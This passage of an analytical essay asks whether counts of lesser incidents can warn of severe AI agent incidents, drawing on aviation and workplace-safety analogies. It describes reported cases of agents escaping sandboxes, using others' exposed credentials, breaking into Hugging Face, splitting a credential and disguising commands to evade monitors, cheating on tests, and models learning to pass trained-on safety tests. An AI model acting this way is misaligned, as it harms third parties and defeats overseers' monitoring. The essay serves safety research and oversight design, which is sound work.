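OpenAI also found that the message board attracted agents with hopeless tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. Bouke calculates how much more likely a never-solved task was to come up. Suppose that agents discussed D tasks in all. Then

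share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93D / 198

share of solved tasks discussed = 0.07D / 700

Dividing the first share by the second cancels D and gives a ratio of about 47. For example, if agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 47% of the never-solved tasks and 1% of the solved ones. (Bouke's text misprints 0.07 as 0.97 in one place, but the result uses 0.07.)

The ratio counts tasks rather than agents, so a task discussed by 50 agents counts the same as a task discussed by one. It also doesn't separate a task's difficulty from the time agents spent on it. An agent stops when it solves its task, so one that can't solve it has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. If agents spent ten times as long on never-solved tasks, the ratio per hour of work would be a little under five.

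A task that was never solved isn't necessarily impossible, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is well above 22%, so some impossible tasks may count as solved because a model cheated. The ratio between impossible and possible tasks could therefore be higher or lower than 47.

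Even so, a developer could use this finding before a test starts by listing the tasks that no model has solved. The list would show which agents to watch most closely, but not when to stop the test, since the same tasks would be on it in weeks when nothing went wrong.

### Why the early events look like warnings

The early events were much more like the break-in than a sprained ankle is like a refinery explosion. In May, agents were already using the package store to reach the internet and pass messages, and using Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online. In July they did the same things with more skill and on a much larger scale.

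The May events might also have been precursors in the strict sense of helping to cause the later ones. The model that did most of the damage trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI says this training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made it easier for agents to think of using the store as a message board during the July tests.

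Some of the lesser events may themselves have been severe actions. On 26 May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create files and a small relay for web traffic on the site. This did far less harm than the July attack, but it was still unauthorised use of other people's accounts. The two incidents involved the same kind of behaviour but may not belong to the same chain of events, because the May incident happened in unrelated research work and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the July attack.

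Wijk and colleagues at the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the break-in. An agent that used the board therefore seems to have had a 58% chance of joining. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the break-in was growing, more than 90% joined.

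Although 700 agents joined the attack, it counts as one event for estimating how often a message board leads to a break-in, because the agents did not join independently. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted instructions, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. If no agent had found that weakness, the number that joined might have been close to zero.

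OpenAI's account describes message-board use in May, late June and July. If these are counted as three episodes, one of them led to a major break-in at another company. One in three is compatible with a true probability per episode anywhere from under 1% to about 91%, even before allowing for episodes that nobody found.

### How many similar events led nowhere

Investigators reconstructed the sequence by working backwards from a disaster. OpenAI's list of key events begins before the failed attempt, on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the store. At the time, nobody would have described that file as the beginning of anything. After a different disaster, investigators would have picked out different early events, which would probably have looked just as ominous.

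The value of the 8 May attempt as a warning depends on how many other agents had tried and failed to reach the internet. If there were ten such attempts that spring, a developer should probably have treated each as an emergency, but stopping work for each of 100,000 would have been absurd. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with either number. The company has not published how many attempts there were, or how many alerts like the one on 27 June turned out to be harmless.

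The outside investigation couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that left out the events of May and the question of whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later.

Seven of the 22 incidents in Bouke's collection involved several agents, and in all seven the agents improvised a shared channel. Two were the Hugging Face attack and the May activity in OpenAI's package store. In others, agents left messages on a public wiki or shared files through public hosting sites. This suggests that improvised channels often lead to something much milder than a break-in, but the collection includes only cases that developers found and published.

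Anthropic's search of its own tests shows how often the models broke into real systems, but not how many runs contained a milder event and ended safely. The search also came late. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that the earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

A better count may be possible because Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR counted one type of lesser event in all those transcripts, including the uneventful ones, it could estimate how often such an event is followed by a break-in.

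### A reassuring count from the wrong runs

OpenAI had a large monitoring system before the break-in. In March 2026 it reported that one of its models had reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. The flagged behaviour included disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

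If the total was 20 million runs, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs. The rule of three puts the rate of top-level events below about one in 6.7 million, provided the monitor missed none. Few other published figures on agents have such a large denominator.

The July tests fell outside OpenAI's monitoring, which the company says had focused on internal coding work rather than research. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have caught the early activity if it had been running. The May training runs were research too. The absence of top-level alerts in March was therefore evidence about a different set of runs, however many millions the monitoring covered.

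The difference in setting probably mattered a great deal. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial coding agents cut the rate of such attacks by more than 99%. If, as a rough illustration, severe events are 100 times as common in the barer research setting, a limit of one in 6.7 million for coding runs would become one in 67,000 for research runs, and in July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. The models were also different, and OpenAI had trained the main one to be highly persistent.

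So the March figures could be accurate and still give no usable warning about July. A count of lesser events can serve as a warning only if it comes from the place where the severe event might happen.

### Close calls near Washington

Investigators of a midair collision had the kind of denominator that is missing for OpenAI's agents. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

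In a preliminary report in March 2025, the agency counted earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport. There were 944,179 commercial flights from October 2021 to December 2024. In 15,214 cases, a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and in 85 of those they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

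The wider definition gives one encounter for every 62 flights, or about 13 a day, which would be too many to investigate individually. Many of these were probably legal and routine. The narrower definition gives one for every 11,000 flights, or about two a month, which would be few enough to investigate each one.

Even when the number of close calls is known, it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the danger. Adding the collision to the 85 close calls gives an estimate of one disaster in 86 events, but because there was only one collision, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 16 to one in 3,400. The period also ends when it does because of the crash. If the count included ten earlier years with close calls at the same rate and no collision, the estimate would fall to about one in 350.

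The close calls still showed where planes and helicopters were coming too near each other, and a regulator could have moved the helicopter route without knowing whether to expect a collision in one year or in 50. The NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, includes the placement of the route close to a runway approach. It also includes the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to review available data regularly and to act on recommendations about collision risk.

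A warning on the night of the DCA midair collision came too late to be much use. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a conflict alert that was audible in the control tower about 20 seconds before the impact. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. The crew didn't receive part of that instruction because someone on the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. In one study that Homendy cites, expert controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice abnormal events, depending on the event.

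Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, also says that harmless encounters can make people less alert. Controllers at the airport often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight. Because this had worked so many times, a controller would expect it to work again and might be slower to notice when it didn't. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Agents had been misusing the package store for weeks without serious harm when staff let the June run continue, though OpenAI doesn't say why they did.

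### An alarm rule and its false alarms

An alarm for every attempt to cross a boundary would not have worked at OpenAI. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, coding agents ran into a block in about a third of trials, usually while doing ordinary work. At that rate, a launch of 30,000 agents would produce about 10,000 alarms. An alarm for cheating would not have worked either. By 20 July, the part of the package store that agents used as their main message board held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents were sharing, and Wijk and colleagues found that most of the rest seemed related to cheating on the hacking tests.

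An alarm only for successful crossings would go off much less often. It could alert staff whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, exchanges messages with a separate run, or gains administrator control. Going by OpenAI's account, this alarm would have gone off by 13 May and again on 26 May, 26 June and 8 July. The blocked downloads that Davidovich and colleagues reported would not have set it off.

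Staff would also need a rule for responding to the alarm, because those who received the June alert understood much of what was happening and still let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The June alert was not false, so under this rule the run should have stopped.

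Stopping that run would probably not have been enough. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after the outage in early July, and agents got back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A better rule would also set a condition for restarting, such as a small trial in which the agents no longer try to get out. Closing the route they used last time would not meet that condition.

OpenAI has acted on lesser events. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a persistent model that the company was trying out internally. The company told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another case, the model split a login credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Neither event did serious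 harm, but the company paused the model, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public.

OpenAI says it made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt work less often. It doesn't report how many interruptions were unnecessary. In its evidence about Hugging Face, OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that its system for reviewing agents' commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Those tests used runs that OpenAI already knew were bad, so they measure how much the systems catch but not how often they raise false alarms.

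A developer can still work out how many false alarms it could afford. Suppose that a pause costs $50,000 in staff time and idle computers, that a break-in costs $20 million, and that pausing after a real warning always prevents the break-in. Pausing for every alarm is then worthwhile if at least one alarm in 400 is real. With one real warning a year, the developer could afford 400 alarms a year, or slightly more than one a day.

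Staff would probably lose patience with frequent false alarms before the money ran out. The testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and staff who deal with a false alarm every day might grow careless in the same way. An alarm based on the 85 close calls near Washington would have gone off twice a month, which seems much easier to take seriously.

OpenAI could measure the false alarms without waiting for another disaster. It would fix the rule in advance, apply it to every research run from, say, January to April 2026, and publish how many alarms would have gone off and how many of those came before serious harm. The result would mean more if the rule were also tested on another company's incidents, because a rule designed around the July break-in will fit that break-in.

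The three break-ins by Anthropic's models are a rough trial of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each case a model had reached the internet first. An alarm for messages between runs might never have gone off, but an alarm for internet access should have, though it might have left little time to act. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had no barrier to get past, so there may have been no failed attempts to notice. Anthropic could have prevented these incidents more easily by checking the connection before the tests began.

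## What happens to the count once people act on it or train against it

A count of lesser events becomes harder to interpret once somebody has a reason to lower it. A manager may earn a bonus for a low count, or a developer may train a model to produce fewer of the counted events. The count may then fall because the danger has fallen, or because people report less or fix only what the count includes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

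### Injuries that never reach the log

BP's Texas City refinery paid bonuses partly on its injury rate, and its own staff suspected that people were not reporting every incident. To measure such a gap, researchers need a second record that the company doesn't control. At a large construction site in the north-western United States, a single insurance programme covered the 38 contractors. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compares the programme's medical data with the injury logs that each contractor kept for the federal regulator. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers but omitted another 10.90 per 100, so the contractors recorded only about 22% of the injuries they were supposed to record.

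Companies whose employees thought management took safety seriously left 47% of their injuries out of their records, while companies with a poor safety climate left out 81%. At those rates, a careful company with six injuries per 100 workers would record 3.2 and a careless one with 15 would record 2.9, so the more dangerous company would have the better record. The study didn't test the effect of bonuses directly, and some of the missing injuries may be due to sloppy paperwork.

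Software that logs blocked commands avoids the underreporting that can occur when people's bonuses depend on the count, but it can't log everything. An aborted step usually shows up only if the model writes down its plan before abandoning it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If one model writes down 80% of the harmful plans it abandons and the next writes down 40%, the number of recorded aborted steps will halve even if both models abandon the same number of plans.

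### Near-misses that look like successes

People may also report a near-miss accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near-miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one who failed, although only luck separated the near-miss from a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate their near-misses.

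Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change what people do. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Some of that could be sensible. If someone has seen two floods in four big storms and a fifth storm passes without one, the observed rate falls from 50% to 40%, and worrying a little less is reasonable. But Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, in which case learning from the data doesn't fully explain why they felt safer.

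Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023), in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, found a similar effect among 241 people in and around Milan, 151 of whom lived in areas where the Seveso River floods. All read about the river's history of flooding. A randomly chosen group also read that the river had not overflowed in 2018, when severe weather caused disasters nearby, and saw a picture of the dry riverbed. This group thought flooding was less of a risk and was less willing to take precautions. People in the flood-prone areas showed the effect too, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between them and everyone else.

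The effect isn't universal. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two 1996 hurricanes. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them, but the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached.

How people respond to a near-miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near-miss as a disaster that didn't occur. Dillon calls this a resilient near-miss. In a vulnerable near-miss, people see a disaster that almost happened and are more likely to take precautions. An article from AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, points out that these are ways of seeing an event more than kinds of event. It also claims that safety professionals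 are nearly alone in routinely seeing near-misses as warnings before anything bad happens. The generous ratings that NASA staff gave the lucky manager suggest that technical expertise alone isn't enough to make people see near-misses this way.

Anthropic lists Claude's attempt to shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs among the incidents that auto mode prevented, which encourages readers to see it as a sign of resilience. The same facts would also support a more worrying description, in which the jobs' only protection was a single classifier that misses about a sixth of overeager actions.

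The choice of description matters if it affects how much access the agent gets next. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts on production data per million sessions, and one in 1,000 attempts would do severe damage. The team sees that nothing has gone wrong, improves the agent's instructions, and gives it wider permissions. The new instructions cut attempts to 25 per million sessions, but the wider permissions raise the chance that an attempt does severe damage to one in 100. Expected severe events rise from 0.05 to 0.25 per million sessions, even though the number of attempts has halved.

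### Blocks that disappear with the prompts

Users can lower the count of blocked attempts without changing the agent by turning off whatever does the blocking. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people can be demanding when a question seems worth their attention, although a user may reject a plan just because there is a better way to write the code.

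Many users no longer see the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow every command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

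A developer who counted refusals would see an improvement. Suppose Claude issues 1,000 dangerous commands in a month and users refuse 13.6% of the ones they are prompted about, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

| | Dangerous commands refused | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Every session has prompts | 136 | 864 |
| A quarter of sessions bypass them | 102 | 898 |

Refusals fall by 25%, while the number of dangerous commands that run rises by only 4% because the prompts were catching so few of them. If the prompts had caught 90% of dangerous commands, bypassing them in a quarter of sessions would have more than tripled the number that ran.

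Switching to auto mode should raise the count instead, because auto mode blocks more actions than people do and ignores users' broadest rules. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Any difference between July's and September's blocks would therefore mostly reflect how many people had changed modes.

Even the number of blocks per session could mislead. Users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so a session may now contain more work and more chances to be blocked. It would be better to divide blocks by the number of actions checked. Developers could also run the checking model afterwards on a sample of sessions in which users had bypassed it, if those users agreed. This wouldn't protect anyone, but it would show whether dangerous commands had become rarer or were just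 no longer being checked.

### Training on the test

Developers can also lower a count by training the model on the behaviour being counted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training on one measure of misbehaviour also reduces misbehaviour that the measure doesn't cover. It uses fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These actions would be severe in real life, but the same question applies to counts of lesser events.

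In tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

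In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on this set lowered the test rate just as far with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model had the best overall score on a broad audit.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. That is plausible, but reasons alone can't explain the difference, because the largest set of test-like examples also included them. Making the examples look unlike the test wasn't enough either. The test rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The improvement seems to have needed both good reasoning and a setting different enough that the model couldn't just learn to recognise the test.

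Released models show the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, scored 0%. The two models looked about equally safe on this test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

The audits didn't count severe actions in real use, so they can't show how much risk remained, but they did show that the test had become a poor predictor. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice examples may therefore be an exception.

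Training against a published measure is also becoming easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked unsupervised on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For all ten, it found ways to train models that improved their scores on public benchmarks without making them less capable. If a developer can improve almost any public score this way, the score alone will be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

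### Why a ratio may not survive post-training

In the earlier example of broken freezes and destructive commands, post-training halved the number of broken freezes but barely changed the rate of severe events. A developer who applied the old ratio to the new count of broken freezes would have predicted about 1.9 severe events per million runs, but the true figure was 3.6.

Sorting events by type would solve that problem, but training can change the severities too. A developer who trains the model against the log of blocks penalises only the attempts that the barrier caught. The model might learn to stop making such attempts, or it might learn which ones the barrier misses. In the second case, the attempt rate could fall while the yield rose, and the few attempts left in the log would be weak evidence about the successful ones.

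The same training may also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. A ratio measured on last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's, even if the developer uses the same post-training for both.

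### Keeping some measures out of training

People count lesser events in order to do something about them. If an agent keeps trying to delete training jobs, its developer should fix the problem even if the fix makes the count less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this view. It attributes the unauthorised break-ins during cybersecurity tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in reports on earlier models.

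A developer can act on some measures and keep others out of training. The blackmail test stopped being informative about Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had trained that model on similar cases, but it remained informative about the experimental models that had learned only from the advice examples.

Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something similar with auto mode. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. If the unseen attacks had started with the 12% miss rate that Anthropic gives for both sets together, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Some of the improvement evidently carried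 over to the unseen attacks. But the same company wrote both sets, which may have shared a style, and the attacks were synthetic. The trial also tested only the classifier, not the model's tendency to overreach.

A scheme for an agent could work as follows:

1. Before post-training, the developer divides its tests and types of lesser event into a working set and a reserve. It does this by situation, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides. Retries of blocked commands in coding might go into the working set, and use of other people's credentials in office work into the reserve.
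2. A separate team holds the reserve. The people who train the model can use the working set as they like, but they see only total scores from the reserve, and only at dates fixed in advance.
3. After each round of post-training, the separate team measures the conditional severities again by replaying attempts in a sandbox with the barrier removed. It also plants dangerous commands to check the barrier.
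4. The team compares the logs with a record that neither the agent nor its users can edit, such as a list of the files and database rows that have changed.
5. When the developer trains on a reserved test, or publishes it, the team retires that test for later models and writes a new one.

The limit on access in the second step matters because people can overfit to a test just by looking at its scores. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and tries each on 300 reserved cases. By chance, the best will probably fail only about 7% of the time. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the score will suggest an improvement that never happened.

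Once a test is published, a model's initial training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one test when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. The reserve should vary such details, or it may measure only how the model behaves under its own name.

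If the reserved cases reveal a serious failing, the developer can't responsibly ignore it, but training directly on those cases would make them useless as an independent test. The developer could instead look for the cause and train on quite different examples, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their advice conversations, then check whether the score on the reserved cases improves. If waiting for that would be too dangerous, the developer should restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime.

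After a round of post-training, the results could fall into several patterns:

| Working set | Reserve | Severe actions in a sandbox | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Fall | The training reduced a broader tendency |
| Falls | No change | No change | The training fixed only what it covered |
| Falls | Falls | No change | The reserve is too similar to the working set, or severe actions have other causes |
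| Falls | Rises | Any result | The model may have moved to other kinds of overreach |

A reserve would need a few hundred cases to distinguish these patterns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 10% to 5%, the team would need about 430 independent runs before the training and as many after it. Severe actions are so much rarer that the team would have to measure them on tasks that give the agent a strong incentive to take them.

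The developer could test the scheme before relying on it. It would train one model narrowly on the working set and another by a method that had already carried over to independent audits, until both had the same working score. The team with the reserve would then try to tell which was which without knowing how either had been trained. Kutasov and colleagues already have a suitable pair. Their largest set of test-like examples and their advice examples both lowered the test rate to about 1% but led to different results on the broad audit. A team that was only guessing would be right half the time with one pair, but would get nine or more of ten pairs right only about 1% of the time. If the team did no better than chance, the developer would have no reason to trust a fall in the reserved count.
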